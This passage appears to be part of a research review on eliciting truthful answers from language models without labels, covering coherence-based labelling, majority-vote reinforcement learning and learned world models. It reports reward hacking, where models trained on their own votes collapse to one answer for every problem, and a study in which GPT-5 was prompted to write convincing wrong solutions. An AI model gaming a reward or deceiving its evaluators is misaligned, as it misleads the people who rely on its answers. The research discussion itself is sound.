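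Even examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap when included in a prompt. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples did make the task clear to the model. Part of the original gap also came from bad prompt formatting. Wen and colleagues ended their prompts with a space, after which Llama tends to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the model's answers before any elicitation.

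Shrivastava and colleagues found a more serious problem with the TruthfulQA result. The rule for contradictions used the answer key to group the answers to each question, so all the false answers had to receive the same label. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, for example, are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that does not host a national government. A model that labelled one of them false would automatically label the other three correctly. The TruthfulQA labels therefore depended partly on the answer key, and 90.9% overstates what ICM can do without it.

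They also couldn't reproduce ICM's results on two other tasks using the published code and the same settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Knowing when to stop would have required the true labels. ICM was slow because scoring one new label means predicting every existing label again. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four powerful processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

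The simple methods mostly didn't improve with more training examples, and ICM may have the same limit. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to 30,000, models trained on true labels became about ten percentage points more accurate, while some of the simple methods fell to 50 to 55% accuracy. A small set of examples may only need to show the model which of its abilities to use, while a large set with true labels can teach it something new.

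### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why fitting answers together could make them more accurate. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set. The model predicts the first answer, then the second given the first, and so on:

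$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

An efficient code can use three bits to describe an outcome with a probability of 1/8, because there can be at most eight such outcomes. Similarly, a set of answers with a coherence of −20 takes about 20 bits to describe. Making the answers more coherent means finding a set with a shorter description.

The most coherent set of answers isn't always made up of the most likely individual answers. In an example by Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody uses it on only one of them. The rest choose between two other sauces for burgers and two for fries, with 17.5% choosing each combination. Mustard is a more likely choice for burgers (35%) than mayonnaise (30%). But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair, and takes 1.7 bits to describe, compared with 2.5 for mustard on burgers and ketchup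 on fries.

ICM scores answers slightly differently, predicting each one from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. If everyone who puts mayonnaise on their burger also puts it on their fries, and vice versa, the pair's mutual predictability is perfect. This is true even if only 1% of people use mayonnaise, in which case the pair takes 6.6 bits to describe. Mutual predictability can therefore favour a set of answers that is unlikely as a whole, such as a conspiracy theory, as long as its parts imply each other.

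Qiu and colleagues then prove a limit on how misleading a coherent set of answers can be when some questions have known answers. Suppose a person has checked N randomly chosen questions. With probability 1 − δ, the difference between accuracy on those N questions and accuracy on all of them is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

If a set of answers has a coherence of −20 bits and we allow a 5% chance that the limit fails (δ = 0.05), the limit is 0.48 with 100 labelled examples and 0.15 with 1,000. If the answers are right on 95% of the labelled examples, they must be right on at least 47% of all questions in the first case and 80% in the second.

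The reason is that few sets of answers can have short descriptions. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most about a million sets can have a coherence of −20 or higher. Even among a million sets, it is very unlikely that a mostly wrong one would do well on 1,000 labelled examples by luck. Longer descriptions allow more sets and weaken the guarantee. The model would have to give each of 1,000 yes/no answers a probability of about 98.6% on average for them to take 20 bits. At 90%, they would take 152 bits, and the limit with 1,000 labels would be 0.39.

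Without labels, the formula gives no information about accuracy. Labels are needed to distinguish coherent answers that are true from coherent answers that are false, and coherence only reduces how many are needed. Qiu and colleagues offer no proof for the fully unsupervised case, but they conjecture that pretraining supplies the labels indirectly. A pretrained model has learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it true, so answers that fit the model should also tend to fit that text.

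This is also their reply to the worry that the method will settle on a conspiracy theory. Most such theories contradict what the model learned in pretraining, which makes them less coherent under the model. As in BonJour's reply to the isolation objection, something other than coherence connects the beliefs to the world. The argument is weakest where the training text is sparse or where most writers share a mistake. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the error can become arbitrarily large when the new questions have little to do with what the model has learned. They leave open whether pretraining provides enough information to identify the truth.

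They also prove that a pretrained model is a good choice for measuring description length, because a model that better matches the source of the true answers gives a better worst-case guarantee. They point out that this doesn't make the method the most accurate in practice, and they haven't compared it with its main rivals.

Krestnikov proposed a similar explanation, since withdrawn, that models prefer correct answers when the errors are harder to compress. In one of the experiments that failed to support it, the false answers were made by adding a number from a fixed table to the correct product. Lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64 made the false rule longer to describe, but the preference for correct answers weakened slightly. This result doesn't refute Qiu and colleagues' theory, because their theory concerns descriptions under an already trained model.

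Qiu and colleagues ran small experiments of their own. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer 100 mathematics problems, then repeatedly replaced some of its answers with new ones based on the rest. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but that round came at different points in different runs, and identifying it required knowing the correct answers. Too much optimisation could also trap the model in a narrow group of coherent but wrong answers, so they kept adding new answers generated from the original prompt.

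In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and deliberately wrong ones meant to convince. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But when Qiu and colleagues measured how much the probability of related solutions rose when the judge scored them together, the honest ones did better. This is encouraging, although GPT-5 was prompted to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might be harder to catch.

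### When another pattern is easier to find than truth

The words "banana" and "shed" are unlikely to cause problems in real data, but other prominent features are common. A reader commenting on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a post announcing ICM, described applying the method to everyday moral dilemmas. The labels ended up separating restraint and self-care from assertiveness and risk-taking, which is a coherent distinction but not one between right and wrong.

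In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this systematically with CCS, several other probes and bootstrapping. They chose bootstrapping over ICM because it gives similar labels for much less computation. The task was to pick which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was correct. Mentioning in the prompt that a professor agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The professor's opinion probably did more harm because it was more prominent to the model.

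Features already in the data also caused errors. One test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact whose political leaning was uncorrelated with their accuracy. When the prompt was about whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were some combinations of many probes, but these did not solve a similar problem with online comments. Most methods detected toxicity in the comments about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt was only about sexual explicitness.

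Unbalanced data also caused problems, though less predictably. The probes trained without labels did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when half were, but they did as well or better when none were. Someone using these methods on a new problem wouldn't know the balance in advance, since finding it would require labels.

A good method should express little confidence about questions that have no correct answer. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms, and measured how much of the variation in the methods' scores came from the mathematics. The figure would be 50% if a method were equally confident about both and close to 100% if it stayed neutral on the politics. It was below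 60% for every method without labels for these questions, although some were good at recognising correct mathematics. They also report that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are highly coherent, because a person's political opinions often predict each other.

No method did reliably well on all these problems. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models and didn't let them reason in writing before answering, so stronger models might do better. The experiments also left out methods that train the whole model. But the same features would be hard to notice in a real application because, without an answer key, labels that track a professor's opinion can look just as coherent as labels that track the truth.

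### Adding easy questions with known answers

People can often label easy examples of a task even when they can't judge the hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation is when training on the easy examples improves performance on the hard ones. The easy labels could complement unsupervised methods by showing which of several coherent patterns is the right one.

Earlier studies disagree about how well this works. Peter Hase and others (2024) found that training on easy examples was almost as good as training on hard ones, while other studies found that hard examples worked best. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six collections into ten levels of difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had answered them, and then trained models on one level at a time. The training helped most with questions of similar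 difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, the models sometimes did worse than before training.

Choosing easy examples is also difficult because the examples people find easy may not be easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between how difficult questions were for the models and human measures of difficulty, such as school grade.

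Canavan and colleagues used statements about which of two numbers is larger as their easy examples. They trained some probes on these alone, and others on both the easy labels and the CCS loss for the harder questions. They also combined many unsupervised probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy statements. These mixtures sometimes beat the other methods, but they only partly prevented the damage from prominent features and did not solve the overconfidence about politics. Labelled number comparisons rule out few of the wrong patterns that a probe could find in a political statement.

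## Majority-vote training: rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Internal coherence maximisation looks for labels that fit together across many questions. A simpler method, majority-vote training, labels each question separately. The model answers the question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every sample that matches it. Because the reward depends only on agreement, this training pushes a model to be consistent whether or not it becomes more accurate. On any single question, it can only entrench the answer the model already favours. In practice, it has made models much better at mathematics, but has sometimes ruined their performance later.

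### What the reward does to a single question

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, A, to a question 70% of the time and the right answer, B, 30% of the time. Two samples agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A vote among three samples picks B about 22% of the time, and a vote among 64 almost never does, so taking more samples makes the majority-vote label more likely to be wrong.

Reinforcement learning then compares each sample's reward with the average for that question. If ten samples contain seven As and three Bs, each A gets 1 and each B gets 0, so the average is 0.7. Training makes A more likely because its reward is above average, and B less likely because its reward is below. A's majority grows each round until the model always answers A. By then, agreement between two samples has risen from 58% to 100%, and accuracy has fallen from 30% to zero. Every sample now gets the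 average reward, so further training on this question changes nothing.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states as a general proposition that training on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most probable answer towards 1. If that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

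The proposition treats each question separately, but a model trained on many questions can earn the reward even more easily. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it could answer "0" to every mathematics problem and always agree with itself.

### Improvement, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw something very close to this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on three collections of problems. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and its most common answer to each problem served as the label. On competition problems from outside these collections, the model at its best was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever collection it had trained on. With two of the three, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

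The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a site for competition training. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the reward jumped. A model trained on the true answers kept improving slowly. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The model also collapsed on one of the easier collections after more than two passes through it.

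The model did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. It soon settled on one answer to each problem, after which the rewards no longer differed between samples. They suspect that a steady supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving the same answer to every problem.

They tried several ways of preventing the collapse. Stopping early worked well, and known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to choose when to stop. Training also stayed stable when the labels came from the original model's votes and were never updated. It stayed stable, too, when they trained only on the third of the problems where the original model's samples agreed most, and the resulting model was about as accurate as one trained on the true answers to the whole collection.

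### Why the method worked at all

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied majority-vote training to the test questions. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the questions before it answers them, without using the correct answers. For each question, the model generates 64 samples, the majority answer becomes the label, and the model trains on 32 of the samples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shafayat and colleagues describe TTRL on their project page as equivalent to their own method used at test time.

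The majority vote also became more accurate. On MATH-500, the most frequent of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% after. This is hard to reconcile with the example of A and B. If training had only moved the model towards its most frequent answer to each question, single samples could have reached 66.4% accuracy, but the vote would not have improved. Training must have turned many wrong majorities into right ones.

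Zuo and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a wrong label can still produce mostly right rewards. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a problem and only two of them are the same. The answer those two share becomes the label, so they earn an undeserved reward, but the other eight correctly earn nothing. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were right but 92% of the rewards were, so about 87% of the rewards must have been right on problems with a wrong label. That is plausible because the original model's wrong answers were scattered. Its most frequent answer to a problem made up only 16.6% of its samples on average.

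Lucky hits can't be the whole explanation. When the label is wrong, most of the rewards may still be right, but all of the positive reward goes to a wrong answer, which trains the model to give that answer more often. A sample with the right answer earns nothing.

Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the labels. Qwen models get better at mathematics even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Training also made answers much shorter. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average answer to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model's may often have been cut off before they were finished.

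### Unrelated errors cancel and shared errors add up

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it is a mistake to consider each question separately. A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and makes a single change to the weights, which all the questions share. In three models, at batch sizes of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question, and the gradients from the other questions accounted for the rest.

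A wrong label therefore has little effect on how the model answers that question. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 of the questions that Wilson and colleagues compared. They estimate that the update from the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of these. The other questions in the batch helped almost exactly as much as they would have with true labels.

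The effect of wrong labels depends on how their errors combine. We can picture each question's gradient as an arrow. A hundred arrows of length 1 add up to an arrow of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if they point in random directions. If the gradients from right labels share a direction and the errors from wrong labels don't, the errors become smaller relative to the combined gradient from right labels as the batch grows.

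To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part that lies along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. The part along it can be longer or shorter than the true-label update, which mostly affects the size of the step. Misdirection, R, is the length of the part at right angles divided by the length of the true-label update:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

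Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong majority. An error arrow has typical length s<sub>e</sub>, and a true-label gradient has typical length s<sub>g</sub>. The symbol ρ<sub>e</sub> measures how far the error arrows point in a common direction, and ρ<sub>g</sub> measures the same for the true-label gradients. A value of 0 means they have no common direction, and 1 means they are identical.

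If ρ<sub>e</sub> is 0, the top of the last fraction stays at 1 while the bottom grows with the batch. Misdirection then shrinks towards zero, however many labels are wrong. If ρ<sub>e</sub> is above 0, the top grows too, and misdirection never falls below about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

Suppose half of the labels are wrong, the two kinds of arrow are equally long, and ρ<sub>g</sub> is 0.02. Assume also that the errors leave the part along the true-label update unchanged. The table shows the angle between the majority-vote update and the true-label update:

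| Errors | Batch of 256 | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0) | 16° | 3° |
| As strongly shared as the true signal (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0.02) | 28° | 27° |

### Measuring the errors

To see which case real models are in, Wilson and colleagues took five models and calculated what the update would be with votes and with true labels, using the same samples for both. Even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions, so the researchers used the agreement between two such updates as the standard. The first two columns of figures are cosine similarities between updates from separate halves of the questions. The last column corrects for the limited number of questions, and estimates the cosine similarity that the two kinds of update would have with an unlimited supply:

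| Model | True labels against true labels | Votes against true labels | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The corrected estimates are all within the margin of error of 1, so on average the votes pushed each model in the same direction as the true answers. (An estimated cosine can exceed 1, although a true cosine can't.) In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors were no more aligned with each other than the gradients from a random reward were. On questions where the majority was right, the average cosine between two questions' true-label gradients was 0.022, and between their errors it was 0.0004.

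The comparison leaves out questions on which every sample earned the same true reward, such as those the model never got right. True labels have no effect on these questions, but a vote can still reward one wrong answer over another. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected estimate stayed close to 1, at 0.985, but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

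They also introduced errors of their own into the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped rewards at random. In the other they flipped about the same number by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so that the errors favoured short answers on every question. These are the corrected estimates:

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
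|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping rewards left the direction of the update intact. In theory, random flips only shorten the step, to 40% of its length when 30% of the rewards are wrong. When the errors followed the length rule instead, the same number of them turned the update slightly away from the true one. Krestnikov found a similar contrast in small models between random errors and errors that followed one false rule.

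Shared errors don't always do this much damage. A reward model trained on human preferences also made errors with a common direction, but its corrected estimate was still 0.982. The damage depends on the direction of the shared errors and their size relative to the true signal.

If training on some questions helps the model answer others in this way, it should also correct wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on votes for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The original model's majority was wrong on 66 of them, and training corrected 13, or 20%. Drawing new samples without training would have changed about 7%. Only three of the 68 correct majorities became wrong.

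### Where the cancelling falls short

True labels still produced a better model. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by about 24 percentage points with vote training and 26 with true labels. So vote training did nearly as well at getting the model to give its most common answer the first time, but much worse at making that answer correct. The 2.5-point improvement in the vote is far smaller than the 19 points in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, which used a different model and trained it on the test questions.

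Vote training also made the model more consistent in its mistakes. The gap between its reward and its accuracy on the training questions grew from 0.09 to 0.15, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 with true labels. The increase came from questions like the one about A and B, where the model gave the same wrong answer more and more often.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap to true labels, so the remaining errors are not just noise that a larger batch would remove. Part of the reason may be that errors from different steps were slightly aligned, so they added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Over nine steps, their average cosine was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true-label gradients.

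These runs were also short, lasting 26 steps of 256 questions, or 6,656 questions in all. Shafayat and colleagues' model had gone through 6,400 to 9,600 questions when its accuracy on DAPO peaked. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped at about the point where accuracy starts to fall. They report that their model's outputs became much more random after step 15, but did not study that stage.

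Their account does suggest how a collapse could accelerate. Once the same answer starts winning the vote on many unrelated problems, the errors on those problems all point in the same direction, and each step makes that answer more common everywhere. Nobody measured the gradients during a collapse in these experiments to check this. Shafayat and colleagues' batches of 16 may also have made things worse, because in Wilson and colleagues' models the common signal outweighed the noise from individual questions only in batches of about 40 or more.

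### Better votes

Fixed labels, one of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies, prevent the votes from drifting towards a single answer, but they go out of date as the model changes. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled their model's samples with the original model's votes. These were right on 33% of the questions, nearly as often as the current votes, which were right on 35%. But they retained only 63% of the update that true labels would have produced, while the current votes retained 98%.

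Another remedy is to check the answers with a tool. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn the reasoning in each sample into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the sample's answer, that sample gets extra votes. Suppose a confirmed sample counts as three votes. If the checker confirms all three Bs and none of the seven As, B wins by nine votes to seven, and training moves towards the right answer. If it also wrongly confirms two of the As, A wins by eleven to nine.

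This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with ordinary majority-vote training to 20.8%. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 95.2% on the easiest problems and from 47.0% to 49.0% on the hardest. Many of the improvements are no larger than the variation between runs. But the program's output is an outside signal, so this method can overturn a large majority.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's own samples, but relies less on the vote when the samples disagree. It treats every answer as a possible label and gives more weight to the frequent ones. If even the most frequent answer has too few votes, it treats all the samples as wrong and makes each of them less likely. It also gives less weight to questions that the original model answered inconsistently.

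Zhang and colleagues stop each sample at several points in the reasoning before the final answer and measure how probable each competing final answer is at that point. A sample's consistency is the share of points at which its own final answer is the most probable. Its volatility measures how late in the reasoning another answer was still more probable. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, consistency averaged 0.89 for right answers and 0.27 for wrong ones. Their method rewards samples whose final answer becomes the most probable early and remains so, with a bonus for less predictable steps.

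The table compares the three methods with ordinary majority-vote training and, where available, with training on true labels. The figures are percentages of right answers:

| Method | Model | Test | Majority vote | With the remedy | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool checks (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.6 | – |
| Tool checks (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 36.4 | 40.0 | – |
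| Penalising low agreement (Yu and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B-Base | Average of six | 42.2 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Penalising low agreement (Yu and colleagues) | OctoThinker 8B | Average of six | 30.6 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Consistent reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Consistent reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CommonsenseQA | 81.9 | 82.8 | 82.5 |

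Yu and colleagues' method made by far the largest difference. In the same comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base, fixed labels reached 43.1% and training on easy problems reached 42.8%, so neither did much better than the ordinary vote. Yu and colleagues' method nearly tied with true labels overall, but only because it beat them on the two science tests. On the four mathematics tests, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for true labels.

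Zhang and colleagues' method scored less than a point higher than the ordinary majority vote in both of its table rows. Its main advantage may be stability, since its rewards stayed accurate during training while vote-based rewards became less reliable.

Other researchers have also tried to learn more from the samples than which answer is most common. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote discards any information the minority answers could provide about which answer is right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers.

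None of these methods would be likely to rescue B without a tool. A has 70% of the votes, so a penalty for weak agreement would not affect it. If the model is confident in A, its reasoning may also reach A early and directly. Methods that rely on the model's own doubts can remove errors it is unsure about, but not errors it is confident in.

### Questions with few possible answers, and shared misconceptions

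Mathematics problems suit majority-vote training because they have many possible wrong answers. Even when the majority answer is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly gets no reward. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a wrong majority makes every reward wrong. Multiple-choice questions are in between. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, Zuo and colleagues' method lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 29.1% to 27.7%. The other five models in their main comparison gained between one and five points, much less than they did in mathematics. With only four options, wrong answers are more likely to match each other, although some of these models may also have known too little science to benefit.

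Unrelated errors on yes/no questions, such as the wrong date for one battle and the wrong capital for one country, could still cancel across a batch because they need not push the weights in a common direction. But many false beliefs share a source. If a model believes that natural substances are safer than synthetic ones, it may be wrong in the same way about pesticides, food additives, herbal remedies and vaccines. Each wrong majority would then reward the same idea, as the length rule rewarded short answers, and a larger batch would not cancel the errors. The model would become more coherent but less accurate on these questions.

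Wilson and colleagues predict that true labels have the greatest advantage over votes where misconceptions are widespread, but all their measurements come from mathematics. Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used science and everyday questions too, but only to test models they had trained on mathematics, so no vote on a popular misconception became a label. To test the prediction, researchers could train one model on votes about questions that share a misconception, and another on votes about questions with the same number of unrelated errors. If the prediction is right, the errors in the first set would have a common direction, and larger batches would help only the second model.

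The answer matters most in fields where claims are hardest to check. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that new and specialised fields may have neither labelled data nor reliable checkers, which is a major reason for training models on their own votes. For example, a Python program can't confirm that a herbal remedy is safe, as it can confirm a sum, because that takes evidence from patients.

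## Separate world models: the proposals of LeCun and Bengio

A model that trains on its own votes gets no evidence from patients or anything else outside itself. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, want to build a different kind of system around an explicit world model. This is an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and changes, from which the system can derive many predictions. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start AMI Labs in Paris. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he regards large language models as a dead end. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal the same year, mainly because he fears that systems trained to imitate and please people will acquire goals of their own.

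An ordinary language model could also form a world model without a separate component, since a good picture of the world helps it predict text. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from small artificial worlds, where researchers know exactly what a correct model would contain.

### Directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on directions through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers trained the models only to predict the next direction, without giving them the map.

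On new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of the models' routes were possible, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. A probe could also read the driver's current intersection from the models' internal activity more than 90% of the time.

But choosing legal next moves can be easy even for a program with no world model at all. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. They therefore tested longer sequences. Driving east and then north usually leads to the same corner as driving north and then east, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. It should also recognise when a continuation is possible from one corner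 but not from another. The table shows the results for three kinds of training routes:

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same continuations after two routes to one corner | Differences between corners recognised | Routes still valid with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | Nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
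| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A model that fails the test with two routes to one corner is inconsistent with itself, because it treats the same onward journey as possible or impossible depending on how the driver arrived. Similarly, o1-mini gave different credences to two wordings of one question. This inconsistency matters because, as the last column shows, the models trained on shortest paths could rarely recover when the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced with another legal one.

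Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes, using real streets wherever they could. Even the map from the model trained on random walks had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

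These results can also support the view that the training data were the problem, since the same kind of network did far better after training on random walks. Unlike shortest paths, random walks include many wrong turns, so they show how a route can continue after one. The random walks also contained 39 times as many tokens as the shortest paths, and the model trained on them was about 17 times larger, which could explain some of the improvement. But the model trained with simulated traffic was just as large and had more than a third as many tokens as the random walks, yet it did no better than the small model trained on shortest paths, so variety probably mattered more than size.

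Experiments with the board game Othello gave a similar result. A model trained on synthetic games produced nearly perfect games even when the researchers interfered with its moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert players, like drivers on the shortest path, avoid most of the situations from which a model could learn the rules of the game or the layout of the roads.

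### Planets without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applied to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

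They then finetuned it on a small amount of new information to see how it would extrapolate. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are their masses and r is the distance between them. After the model had trained on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, its predictions of the rest were poor. The researchers also finetuned it on thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples gave five formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), so the distance made no difference.

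A simple method that looked up the two most similar cases recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. However, the researchers gave this method the true masses, positions and velocities, while the transformer had to work them out from the orbits.

Othello again suggests a reason. When Vafa and colleagues finetuned models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards often had errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. Training a model to predict the next move rewards it only for tracking differences between boards that affect that move. Even so, the training helped with another task. A transformer trained on Othello games learned to tell which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

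The type of network also mattered. Vafa and colleagues tested networks on a very simple world with five positions on a line. They scored how consistently each network treated the same position and how well it told different positions apart, with 1 as a perfect score. A transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92, but no design did well on Othello.

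They also gave o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five solar systems, with ten known forces for each, and asked for the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor. These models are now old, but their training data certainly included Newton's law. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the test mainly shows that the models failed to recognise an unlabelled quantity.

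### Newton's law from an ordinary transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and even after training it represented the bins' positions only imprecisely. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

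Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer the coordinates as numbers and added noise to its training inputs to make it robust to its own errors. When the model was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, as if it were fitting ellipses like Kepler. With only two, it encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly instead.

Basic mechanics makes this less surprising. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

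$$r_{next} \approx 2r_{now} - r_{before} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. A model that sees only two positions has to supply the remaining term from its current distance to the sun, which is the effect of Newton's law. By shortening the input, the researchers had built in an assumption that the recent past is enough to predict the future.

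So a small change in structure can determine which world model a network learns from the same orbits. But the Newtonian version made worse predictions than the Keplerian one, because the Keplerian version fits a curve to many points, which reduces the effect of noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version would do better in unfamiliar situations, which is plausible.

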